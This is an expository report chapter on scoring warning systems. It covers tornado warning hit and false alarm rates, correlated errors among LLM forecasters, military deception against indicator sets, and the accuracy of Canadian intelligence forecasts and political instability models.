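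When a person puts too little trust in a more accurate machine, the two together can do worse than the machine alone. A machine with a d′ of 2 can be right 84 per cent of the time by itself, but the pair is right 82 per cent of the time if a person with a d′ of 1 makes the final decision and shifts the criterion only half as far as the machine's alert justifies.

In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, participants usually gave too little weight to good automated aids and too much to poor ones. In a simulated production task, participants kept responding to a warning light even when it was unrelated to the state of the process. Meyer and Kuchar add that an alert may have other benefits, such as saving effort or helping an operator keep track of a situation. A warning office would do well to tell its analysts how often the machine has been right and to show them its score.

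### Human and AI forecasts

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, can now produce probability forecasts cheaply and in large numbers. An office could ask a dozen of them about every country on its list. The combined forecast will be good if the models make different errors, but recent work suggests that they often make similar ones.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about 568 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

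0.77 probably overstates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave about 30 per cent for everything would both be about 0.3 too high when the event didn't happen and 0.7 too low when it did. Their errors would be almost perfectly correlated even if the small variations in their forecasts were unrelated. So 0.77 can't be used as ρ in the formula above, and it can be safely compared with the human figures only if those were calculated in the same way.

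But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites two 2025 studies which found that the errors of more capable models are more correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84 per cent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. For 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. These were exam-style questions with fixed answers, so the results may not apply to forecasts.

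Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models. Removing Grok 4 from the best team lowered its score by 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but its forecasts differed more from the others'. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for a forecasting company, chose and scored the teams on the same 113 questions and give no confidence intervals, so some of Grok 4's advantage may be luck.

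A larger test gives some support. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of weaker models that could match the strongest model in their group, using weights learned from separate data. They found such a pair in 11 of 16 groups, and adding more models did not consistently help. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so finding one good pair is weaker evidence than it seems unless an office could have picked that pair in advance.

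Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, defines diversity as weak correlation between forecasters' errors rather than a spread of estimates, because random numbers added to a model's forecasts would increase the spread without adding information. Giving each forecaster different material to read may weaken this correlation. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which models given separate pieces of evidence revised their views more substantially than models given the same evidence, and didn't simply follow one another.

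Combining humans with models raises the same issue. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, the best model scored 0.74. Combining it with the best human lowered the score to 0.67. Based on the weighting formula, the score may have fallen because a simple average gives a much weaker forecaster far too much weight, so the result doesn't show that the human had nothing to add.

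Peng and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber, which found that the more accurate an LLM's forecasts are, the more they resemble those of human crowds. Some resemblance is inevitable, because two good forecasters will both be close to the truth. It would be more worrying if humans were copying the models. Spiro looked for such copying in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. Human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than their movement towards the true answer could explain. The test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is only weak evidence that humans are not copying the models.

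For now, an office should probably treat agreement among several LLMs as only slightly stronger evidence than one model's forecast, and ask its analysts to write down their own probabilities before they see any from a model.

### Deception

In signal detection terms, deception is an adversary's attempt to make signal look like noise. Besides hiding its preparations, an adversary can manufacture false signals. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, German intelligence had agents' reports and intercepted radio traffic that both pointed to a large force preparing to land near Calais. The two sources agreed because the Allies were behind both, controlling the agents through British intelligence and staging the radio traffic.

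Combining indicators helps less against a competent deceiver, who tries to hide all of them together, than when they are hidden one at a time, as usually happens by chance. Suppose that each indicator has a hit rate of 0.6 when the enemy does not conceal it and 0.1, the same as in quiet periods, when the enemy does. Each indicator is concealed in 30 per cent of attacks, so its average hit rate is 0.45. If each indicator is concealed independently, a rule that requires three of ten detects 90 per cent of attacks. If the enemy instead hides all ten in 30 per cent of attacks and none in the rest, the same rule detects 71 per cent. More indicators of the same kind would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining misses are attacks in which the enemy conceals every indicator.

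An office can't see this weakness in its records of quiet periods, because nobody is hiding an attack then and the indicators may look independent. The correlation appears only before real attacks, and the office has few examples of those. A new enemy may also use methods that the last one didn't, and an adversary who learns which indicators are on the list can concentrate on them.

The best protection is to choose a set of indicators that no single measure can hide all at once. Radio silence hides every indicator based on intercepted messages, but it doesn't hide trains from a satellite or stop a defector from talking. In the example above, if the enemy's concealment affected only five of the ten indicators, the three-of-ten rule would catch 93 per cent of attacks instead of 71 per cent, with the same false alarm rate of 7 per cent.

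## Hit and false alarm rates of natural hazard warnings

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service issue a tornado warning for an area when they think a tornado has formed or is about to form there. They issued 3,014 in 2025 (Graham, 2026). The service has scored its warnings every year since 1986, and in 2011 it came under pressure to cut false alarms. Its records therefore offer a rare view of what happens when a real warning system changes its criterion.

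### What counts as a hit

Meteorologists call the hit rate the "probability of detection", and they have defined it in several ways. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, separate tornadoes into those warned of before touchdown, those warned of only after touchdown, and those with no warning. The National Weather Service used to count the second group as hits, so a system that detected every tornado after it had formed but never forecast one would have had a perfect hit rate. Brooks and Correia therefore count only warnings issued before touchdown, which lowers the 2016 hit rate from 0.64 to 0.50.

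In October 2007 the service stopped issuing warnings for whole counties and began drawing them around each storm's likely path. It also began dividing each tornado into one-minute segments. The official hit rate is now the share of a tornado's segments that a warning covers, averaged over all tornadoes. Other countries score warnings differently. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025), which covers Canada, allows forecasters a grace period of about ten minutes for weak, brief tornadoes that may end before a warning goes out.

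The service's official average lead time for tornadoes rose from about 5 minutes in 1986 to more than 12 in 2003 (Glahn, 2005), but only because more tornadoes had an advance warning. Before 2007, the average counted every tornado without an advance warning as having a lead time of zero. Brooks and Correia found that tornadoes with an advance warning got about 19 minutes throughout 1986–2011, with no significant trend.

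The present official measure of lead time has a different problem, which is that it can be positive even when the warning came after touchdown. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tornado near Dallas in December 2022. The warning came seven minutes after touchdown, but the official lead time was 2.65 minutes because later segments of the tornado's path had some notice. Public documents still describe the old measure but report figures from the new one. Bewley and colleagues calculate that the new measure adds 0.85 minutes, or 12 per cent, to the average lead time, which implies recent averages of about 8 minutes by the new measure and 7 by the old.

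### The scores

| Warnings | Cases | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | Lead time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2008–2011 | about 1,400 tornadoes a year | 0.66 | about 0.75 | 19 |
| Tornado, 2013–2016 | about 1,400 tornadoes a year | 0.51 | about 0.69 | just under 16 |
| Tornado, June 2024 | 90 warnings | 0.53 | 0.80 | 8.4 |
| Severe thunderstorm, June 2024 | 1,281 warnings | 0.74 | 0.55 | – |
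| Flash flood, June 2024 | 229 warnings | 0.78 | 0.51 | – |

The first two rows use Brooks and Correia's definitions, so their lead times leave out tornadoes without an advance warning. The number of tornadoes is Bewley and colleagues' average for 2008–2022. The other rows come from *Severe Weather Stats for 2024 (thus far)* (2024), preliminary figures posted to an online group. These figures are rough and cover a single month, and their lead time of 8.4 minutes probably counts tornadoes without an advance warning as zeros.

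By these figures, flash flood warnings have a higher hit rate and a lower false alarm ratio than tornado warnings. Because the hazards have different base rates, this doesn't prove that forecasters are better at telling a coming flood from ordinary rain than a coming tornado from an ordinary storm. In 2025 the service issued nearly eight times as many severe thunderstorm warnings as tornado warnings, mostly because damaging wind and hail are much more common than tornadoes. Comparing discrimination would require the false alarm rate for each hazard.

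### The correct silences that nobody counts

Calculating the false alarm rate requires a count of correct negatives, which are occasions when forecasters issued no warning and no tornado came. Finley's 1884 table had this count because he made a forecast for every district twice a day. A modern forecaster can warn at any minute and for any area, so there is no natural way to count correct negatives.

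Glahn describes several attempts to count correct rejections, the times when forecasters rightly issued no warning. One 1990 paper assumed that forecasters make a decision every ten minutes whenever radar shows a storm taller than 40,000 feet. Another from the same year divided the map into a grid and scored each square every hour. Many scorers instead use the critical success index, which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. This index can be calculated without correct rejections, but it changes with the criterion and the base rate, so it doesn't measure discrimination.

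In a 2004 paper, *Tornado Warning Performance in the Past and Future*, Harold Brooks, a meteorologist at the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, excluded trivially easy situations, such as a clear sky, and kept only the difficult ones that require a forecaster's judgment. He assumed that a tornado occurs in one in ten of these difficult cases.

With that assumption, the table can be completed. In 2008–2011, forecasters gave advance warning of about 66 out of every 100 tornadoes. With a false alarm ratio of 0.75, they issued three false alarms for every hit, or 198 in all. If 100 tornadoes come with 900 difficult cases without a tornado, the false alarm rate is 198/900, or 0.22. The value of d′ is then *z*(0.66) − *z*(0.22), or about 1.2. (This is approximate for another reason as well. The hit rate counts tornadoes and the false alarm ratio counts warnings, and one warning can cover several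 tornadoes.)

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of tornadoes among difficult cases:

| Share of difficult cases with a tornado | False alarm rate, 2008–2011 | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |

Brooks and Correia call the value of 0.1 arbitrary, but say that curves fitted to several years of data make values as low as 0.05 or as high as 0.2 unlikely. Within that range, d′ varies by a factor of four. The difference between the d′ of 1.2 for tornado warnings and 2.0 for the prostate cancer blood test therefore doesn't show that the blood test is the better detector.

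Changes in d′ from year to year are more trustworthy if the share stays the same. Glahn doubted that it does, because Brooks had given no objective rule for telling easy cases from difficult ones. Forecasters might have come to see some difficult storms as easy, or the reverse, which would have changed the number of cases in the table even if they treated the remaining ones as before. Brooks (2020), in *The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams*, accepts that d′ and the base rate can't be fully separated for real forecasts, but argues that this affects the numbers and not the general conclusions. That seems right for large changes but less certain for small ones.

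### Better forecasts and more willing forecasters

The hit rate for advance warnings rose from 0.26 in 1986 to 0.70 in 2011. In Brooks's model, the rise came partly from better discrimination and partly from a lower criterion. Discrimination improved in the early 1990s, when the service began installing Doppler radars, and again in the early 2000s. In the late 1990s the yearly points moved up along a single ROC curve, as forecasters warned more readily.

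Glahn, who also worked for the National Weather Service, thought this gave too little credit to what he called a phenomenal improvement. He pointed out that scores began to rise before the first new radar arrived and kept rising after nearly all were installed. He listed other likely causes, including networks of volunteer storm spotters, better computer models and training on simulated storms.

The two accounts are compatible. Glahn counts warnings issued during a tornado as hits. By his figures, the hit rate rose from 0.30 to 0.75 between 1986 and 2003, and the critical success index rose from about 0.13 to 0.23. If one in ten difficult cases produces a tornado, these figures imply that d′ rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. If forecasters in 1986 had simply lowered their criterion until they caught 75 per cent of tornadoes, about 87 per cent of their warnings would have been false, compared with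 the actual figure of about 75 per cent in 2003. So forecasters got much better over the whole period, even if some of the rise in the late 1990s came from a greater willingness to warn.

Some of the improvement may also have come from the scoring. Glahn noted that staff search harder for signs of a tornado where they have issued a warning. A weak tornado found inside a warned area turns a false alarm into a hit, while a similar tornado elsewhere may never be recorded as a miss. He thought this effect was real but too small to explain most of the gain. The opposite error can occur where few people live, when nobody sees a tornado and a correct warning is counted as a false alarm. This may be why Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues found, in their study of the 2018 warnings, that fewer warnings verify in sparsely populated areas.

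### How far the false alarm ratio can fall

Brooks started this work in the early 2000s to find out whether tornado forecasters could reasonably aim for a hit rate of 0.8 with a false alarm ratio of 0.5. In his slides, he quotes a stricter claim that, with current science, there was no excuse for a false alarm ratio above 0.25.

His model gives a discouraging answer. These are the hit rates that a system with a d′ of 1.2 can reach at different false alarm ratios, again with a tornado in one difficult case in ten:

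| False alarm ratio | Highest hit rate |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 |

If forecasters cut the false alarm ratio from 0.75 to 0.50 without better evidence, they would lose two-thirds of their hits. To reach 0.50 with a hit rate of 0.8, they would need to discriminate much better, with a d′ of about 2.2. Brooks and Correia estimate that, near the 2008–2011 operating point, the hit rate falls about twice as much as the false alarm ratio.

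The service's official goals have the same problem. According to Bewley and colleagues, it aims for a hit rate of at least 72 per cent and a false alarm ratio of at most 71 per cent. Meeting both would take a d′ of about 1.4. A system with a d′ of 1.2 that just met the false alarm goal would catch about 58 per cent of tornadoes. The official measure of hit rate gives slightly higher figures than Brooks and Correia's, but the difference is probably too small to raise this to 72 per cent. From fiscal 2011 to 2022 the service met its false alarm goal in nine of the twelve years and consistently missed its hit rate goal. A manager who looked at the two results separately might praise forecasters for one and criticise them for the other, although both could result from the same choice of criterion.

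### The change of criterion after 2011

In May 2011 a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri. After that spring's disasters, the US National Weather Service faced calls to reduce false alarms so that people would take its warnings more seriously. The hit rate then fell from 0.70 in 2011 to 0.63 in 2012 and 0.53 in 2013. Brooks and Correia (2016) estimated in *Warnings (Tornado) Facts* that the hit rate fell by about 0.15 and the false alarm ratio by 0.06. Kennedy, Brooks and Correia (2019) analysed the data by region in *NWS Tornado Warnings* and also found significant falls in both measures from 2012.

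If forecasters had only raised their criterion, both rates should have fallen and d′ should have stayed the same. That is almost exactly what happened:

| | 2008–2011 | 2013–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits per 100 tornadoes | 66 | 51 |
| False alarms per 100 tornadoes | 198 | 114 |
| False alarm rate | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| d′ | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Critical success index | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The system therefore seems to have moved down its existing curve. This result depends somewhat on the assumption about correct silences. If a tornado occurs in one difficult case in twenty, d′ fell slightly, from 1.7 to 1.6, and if it occurs in one in five, d′ rose from 0.4 to 0.6. Neither change is large enough to explain the 15-point fall in the hit rate.

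The small rise in the critical success index could have occurred without better forecasts. Stumpf, who scored warnings from 2007 to 2015 minute by minute, also found that the index slowly improved. With equal spreads and a fixed d′, the index is highest when forecasters issue about as many warnings as there are tornadoes. They issued about 2.6 warnings per tornado in 2008–2011 and about 1.7 in 2013–2016. Moving towards one warning per tornado would raise the index from 0.22 to 0.24 with no change in discrimination.

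NBC Philadelphia listed four other possible explanations for the decline: the retirement of experienced forecasters, a larger share of weak tornadoes, changes in how the service verifies its warnings, and chance. Weak tornadoes are harder to detect, but Brooks and Correia found that the mix of tornado strengths barely changed and could account for less than a tenth of the fall in the hit rate. They also considered whether the later years were quieter. Forecasters miss fewer tornadoes and raise fewer false alarms on days with large outbreaks, so a quiet period should have a lower hit rate and a higher false alarm ratio, but the false alarm ratio fell.

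The best evidence that forecasters adopted a stricter criterion for tornado warnings comes from severe thunderstorm warnings, which faced no similar pressure over false alarms and whose scores changed little or not at all in 2012. The same service issues both kinds of warning, so a loss of experienced staff would probably have affected both. However, Bewley and colleagues could not determine why performance declined, though they say a stricter criterion is consistent with the data. There is no memo directing forecasters to wait for a particular amount of evidence, and Brooks and Correia inferred the change entirely from the warning scores.

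Forecasters also began issuing more warnings for 30 minutes, where they had often used 45. A tornado that forms 40 minutes after a warning is issued counts as a hit if the warning lasts 45 minutes and a miss if it lasts 30, so shorter warnings must explain some of the lost hits. But shortening a warning can't by itself turn a false alarm into a hit, so it should have raised the false alarm ratio. A stricter criterion is therefore the more likely cause of the ratio's fall.

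For every 100 tornadoes, forecasters avoided 84 false alarms but missed 15 more tornadoes, so the change was worthwhile if a missed tornado is less than about five and a half times as bad as a false alarm. This comparison doesn't require the number of correct silences. In Brooks's model, forecasters raised their threshold for issuing a warning from about a 12 per cent chance of a tornado to about 18 per cent. By the expected-cost rule, the first threshold is right if a miss is about seven times as bad as a false alarm, and the second if it is about five times as bad.

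Most of the additional misses were tornadoes in the two weakest classes, EF0 and EF1 on the Enhanced Fujita scale, which runs to EF5. These typically do light to moderate damage, so a single cost ratio for all tornadoes is misleading. The ratios above look low for a choice between a needless trip to the basement and a tornado without warning, but a warning of an EF0 may be worth only a few false alarms. Brooks and Correia knew of no study that had estimated the costs, so the service changed its criterion for the whole country without a calculation to justify either the old setting or the new one.

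The change also lasted. Brooks treats 2012–2019 as one period in his slides, and the detection goal had still not been met in 2022. Bewley and colleagues also found large differences between local offices, even where tornadoes were about equally common, and could not identify the cause. Some offices may simply warn more readily than others. Plotting each office on an ROC diagram would help show which ones need better training or equipment and which have only chosen a different criterion.

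### Lead time against accuracy

A forecaster who waits usually has better evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that d′ is 0.6 half an hour before a tornado could form, 1.2 a quarter of an hour before and 2 just before touchdown. If the forecaster is to catch 66 per cent of tornadoes, 85 per cent of the earliest warnings would be false, compared with 75 per cent of the middle ones and 43 per cent of the last. Every hazard with evidence that builds up over time involves the same choice between earlier warnings and fewer false ones. In earthquake early warning, for example, a few more seconds of recorded shaking give a better estimate of the earthquake's size, but places near the fault may already have felt the damaging waves.

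A higher criterion also shortens lead time when evidence is building up, because the evidence takes longer to reach it. This happened after 2011, when the average lead time for tornadoes with an advance warning fell from 18.8 minutes to 15.6. The drop was about the same for weak and strong tornadoes. The share of tornadoes that got a warning only once they were on the ground rose to 12.4 per cent, almost 40 per cent above the earlier trend. For some of these, forecasters had probably waited for more evidence and got it when the tornado appeared. Shorter warnings also contributed to the fall in lead time, since a 30-minute warning can't give 40 minutes' notice.

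The lost three minutes may have mattered little to people who still got a warning. Brooks and Correia cite a 2008 study by Simmons and Sutter in which lead times of up to 15 minutes were associated with fewer deaths, with little or no further reduction beyond that. A hospital that needs to move patients might benefit from more time. Brooks and Correia also cite a survey in which members of the public preferred an average lead time of a little over half an hour.

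The service partly avoids the choice by issuing two kinds of alert. A tornado watch means that tornadoes are possible across many counties, and a warning follows if a particular storm becomes threatening. *Evaluation of NWS Watch and Warning Performance* examined warnings from 1997 to 2007 and found a much higher hit rate, with slightly fewer false alarms, when a watch was already in force. A lower criterion could explain the additional hits but would have produced more false alarms. Forecasters may put watches where tornadoes are easier to recognise, or a watch may make forecasters and spotters pay closer attention. The data don't show which explanation is right.

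To warn earlier without raising more false alarms, forecasters need better evidence sooner. The most prominent attempt to provide it is the Warn-on-Forecast System, which is intended to let forecasters issue warnings based on predicted storms, before radar shows clear signs of a tornado. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026) claims that the system has already proved capable of lead times of up to two hours. The weather service began using it on a demonstration basis in 2025. Two hours is a best case, however, and the claim comes from the laboratory that developed the system. A fair test would compare hit rates and false alarm ratios at the same lead time, with and without the system.

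### Why storms are easier to score than attacks

The main advantage of tornadoes is their number. With 1,400 tornadoes a year, the margin of error on an annual hit rate is only about three percentage points, or somewhat more because tornadoes come in outbreaks. A 15-point fall was therefore unmistakable within two years. About 165 events before the change and 165 after it would be needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the same fall at the usual level of statistical significance. At the rate of Davis's five major surprises in half a century, it would take about 1,600 years to collect 165 events.

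Forecasters usually learn within an hour whether a storm they warned about has produced a tornado, and damage surveys settle most doubtful cases within days. Because a warning can't prevent a tornado, a good warning is recorded as a hit rather than a false alarm.

Physics helps meteorologists improve their forecasts and interpret the scores. They know which kinds of rotation and wind tend to precede a tornado, and the same physical laws apply to storms in Kansas and Alabama. They can therefore learn from thousands of past storms and test a new radar or model on cases from elsewhere. Intelligence analysts have no similar theory for judging how much one government's decision to go to war resembles another's.

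Finally, storms don't react to the warning criterion. When forecasters began to demand more evidence in 2012, the signal and noise distributions apparently stayed where they were. An enemy who learned of such a change could keep preparations just below the new threshold. The loss of hits would then be larger than the old ROC curve predicts.

Other natural hazards share only some of these advantages. Major tsunamis and large volcanic eruptions follow physical laws rather than anyone's intentions, but they are so rare that a scorer has about as few cases to work with as for wars. An eruption can also follow months of volcanic unrest, so the scorer has to decide how long an alert may stay in force before it counts as false.

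## How accurate intelligence forecasts and conflict models have been

Few intelligence agencies have let anyone score their forecasts. The best-known exception is a Canadian unit whose analysts did very well, but the events they forecast happened roughly half the time. Statistical models of civil war and political collapse are used to predict much rarer events, and most of their alerts have been false.

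### Six years of Canadian forecasts

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Barnes ran their division. Mandel wrote in *Policy Options* that Barnes had introduced a fixed set of probability words with numerical equivalents, in which "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10 and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10. The numbers stayed in internal versions of the reports, so readers of the finished reports saw only the words.

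One forecast was that two countries were very unlikely to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two experts from outside the division later determined which forecast events had happened. As a check, both judged the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90 per cent.

If a probability above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the event will happen, 94 per cent of the forecasts were right. The AUC was also 0.94, with a standard error of only 0.007:

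| Forecasts | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.940 |
| By senior analysts | 0.951 |
| By junior analysts | 0.909 |
| Easier | 0.966 |
| Harder | 0.913 |

Senior analysts, most of whom had more than four years in the unit, wrote about two-thirds of the forecasts. They outperformed junior analysts by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Mandel and Barnes found no significant difference in AUC between more and less important forecasts, or between those with time horizons under six months and those with longer ones.

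They also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. The analysts scored 0.074, and the score splits into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first number is the variance of the outcomes, which depends only on how often the events happened. It is also the score someone would have got by using the overall frequency as the probability of every event. The second is the credit for discrimination and the third is the penalty for poor calibration. The analysts' forecasts therefore explained 0.182/0.240, or 76 per cent, of the variance. The best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock explained about 20 per cent, though Mandel warns that the two studies differ in too many ways to explain the gap quickly.

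The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more to policymakers. People are usually overconfident on hard questions, so Mandel and Barnes suspect that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their judgements to sceptical managers and officials. That seems plausible, but the study didn't test it.

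### Correcting the underconfidence

An agency that knows its forecasts are too timid can make them more extreme. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability *f* with:

*t* = *f*^*a* / (*f*^*a* + (1 − *f*)^*a*)

The recalibration raises the odds of each forecast to the power *a*. Of the values of *a* tried from 1 to 3, 2.2 gave the best calibration. With that value, a forecast of 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes about 92 per cent, or 11 to 1. The typical gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

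The analysts used a scale with only nine values, so Mandel and Barnes also tested a version that rounds each corrected number to the nearest value on the scale. This version changes 0.75 to 0.9, 0.9 to 1 and 0.1 to 0, and the typical gap is 4.6 points. They chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably help new forecasts somewhat less. They advise other agencies to study their own records before adopting it.

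The rounded version would be dangerous for strategic warning. It would have changed Grabo's 10 per cent for Pearl Harbor to zero. Even the original scale has nothing between 0 and 10 per cent, so these analysts could not record the 1 per cent probability at which a government with a cost ratio of 100 should act.

### The forecasts left out

The 1,514 forecasts are about two-thirds of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts in the division's reports. Mandel and Barnes left out 372 that had no numerical probability, usually because the analyst had written "could" or "might". They dropped another 381 because it was unclear whether the event had happened, and 48 because a team had written them or some data were missing.

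The missing forecasts could have been worse than the rest, so Mandel and Barnes ran two separate checks. Giving the ambiguous cases partial outcomes of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 raised the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090. Treating the vaguely worded forecasts as 50 per cent gave 0.097. Both results are still far better than 0.240. The first check is lenient, though, because partial outcomes reduce the penalty for a confident mistake. If an analyst gives an event a 90 per cent chance, an outcome of 0.5 adds a squared error of 0.16, but the error would be 0.81 if the event clearly had not happened.

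In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), the same researchers extended the work to 3,622 forecasts. This time they translated the analysts' words into numbers, which they could do for 2,013 forecasts. Discrimination and calibration were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. The other 1,609 forecasts, or 44 per cent, were too imprecise to code. Even when the researchers assigned each of these a probability of 50 per cent, the full set did much better than various guessing strategies.

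The follow-up also examined whether the analysts had done well by forecasting mainly easy things. The key judgements, which analysts put at the front of their reports, were as accurate as the rest. If easy topics explained the good results, near-certain forecasts should have discriminated best, but those at 5 per cent or below and 95 per cent or above discriminated less well than the others. These findings are good evidence against that explanation, but the second is less reassuring for strategic warning, because forecasts of rare disasters usually belong at 5 per cent or below.

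Neither study could count events that no analyst had thought to forecast. The first covered the Middle East and Africa up to the end of 2011, which included the start of the Arab uprisings. If nobody in the division had written a forecast about a revolution in Tunisia, for example, the revolution would not have counted as a miss. A scorer can avoid this by listing the countries and events in advance and requiring a probability for each.

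### Why other officials looked overconfident

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed nearly 1,900 national security officials at four military colleges in North America and Europe. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time.

| | Mandel and Barnes | Friedman |
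|---|---|---|
| People | 15 analysts in one Canadian division | 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries, 73% of them active-duty military |
| Task | Forecasts for real intelligence reports | Surveys of 30 to 40 statements, mostly about present facts |
| Choice of topics | The analysts' own specialist subjects | Military, economic and political questions set by the researcher |
| Review | By managers, and often by colleagues | None |
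| Average Brier score | 0.074 | 0.280 |
| Main error | Underconfidence | Overconfidence |

A typical survey question asked whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. An expert on Yemen might not know the answer and had no time to find out. Friedman describes the results as a measure of intuition rather than real analysis. The difference between facts and forecasts doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because overconfidence was even greater on the 2,546 forecasts that Friedman collected. Differences in expertise, time, review and the choice of questions probably explain it better.

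The two studies don't contradict each other, but they show that no single correction suits everyone. Friedman advises officials to treat a judgement that feels like 90 per cent as closer to 60. That advice would have made the Canadian forecasts considerably less accurate, because they needed to move from 90 per cent towards 100.

The officials in Friedman's study could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but they were so poorly calibrated that 68 per cent of them would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" every time. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average Brier score from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better). That is still worse than the 0.250 scored by always answering 50 per cent.

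Friedman also found that officials were biased towards believing whatever statement he presented. He asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 questions of this kind, the two average answers added up to 110 per cent instead of 100. He calls this a bias towards false positives. This differs from raising too many false alarms, because the statement someone wrongly believes can be reassuring, such as a prediction that Russia and Ukraine will declare a ceasefire.

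The Canadian division may also be unusual among intelligence offices, because its manager required numbers and already tracked outcomes. Friedman cites two smaller studies of American intelligence that found worse results. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation and found that they were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts on various subjects and found them poorly calibrated overall, with errors in both directions.

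### Why the Canadian result says little about rare events

The variance of a set of yes-or-no outcomes is the share of events that happened times the share that didn't. Mandel and Barnes's variance of 0.240 equals 0.4 × 0.6, so about 40 or 60 per cent of the forecast events happened. An event with a yearly probability of 1 per cent is much rarer than the events in their study.

Many of these "events" were also not events in the ordinary sense, and a hit in this study can be a correct prediction that nothing would change. For example, one forecast held that distrust between a country and an armed group was almost certain to stop them from forming a stronger alliance, so the forecast event happened if no such alliance formed. The hit rate therefore isn't the share of dangerous developments that the analysts warned about.

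Suppose the analysts were equally accurate whether or not the event happened, with a hit rate of 0.94 and a false alarm rate of 0.06. If 40 per cent of the events they assess happen, 91 per cent of their alerts will be correct. If 1 per cent happen, only 14 per cent of their alerts will be correct.

There is also little reason to expect the same rates for rare events. An analyst who follows a country closely can often predict the result of an election or whether a ceasefire will hold, because similar things have happened there before. The analyst has no such experience to draw on when predicting a country's first civil war. If 15 of the 1,514 forecasts had concerned wars that broke out, the analysts could have missed all 15 and still been right 94 per cent of the time. The overall AUC doesn't show how well they did on such cases.

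### The Political Instability Task Force

For rarer events, the best evidence comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) tried to predict, two years ahead, which stable countries would fall into civil war, genocide or a sudden collapse of democratic or central authority. They counted 141 such episodes in about 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, a base rate of 1.9 per cent.

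Their model uses only four facts about a country: its regime type, its infant mortality, whether at least four of its neighbours have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. Regime type mattered most. Other things being equal, the odds of instability were more than 30 times as high in partial democracies whose politics had split into hostile factions as in full autocracies.

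To build the model, Goldstone and colleagues compared each of 117 onsets with three stable countries from the same region and year. They set the threshold so that the model was about equally accurate for both groups, and it correctly classified 80 per cent of onsets and 82 per cent of stable cases. About 60 per cent of its alerts in this sample were true, but a quarter of the cases were onsets because of the three-to-one matching.

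They then tested the model on every eligible country from 1995 to 2004, updating its weights each year with earlier data only. An alert meant that a country was in the riskiest fifth of the world:

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| No alert | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model's hit rate was 86 per cent and its false alarm rate 19 per cent, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. Only 7 per cent of its alerts were correct. The model was right 81 per cent of the time overall. Someone who always predicted stability would have been right 98 per cent of the time, but would have missed all 21 onsets. With so few onsets, the true hit rate could plausibly be between about 64 and 97 per cent.

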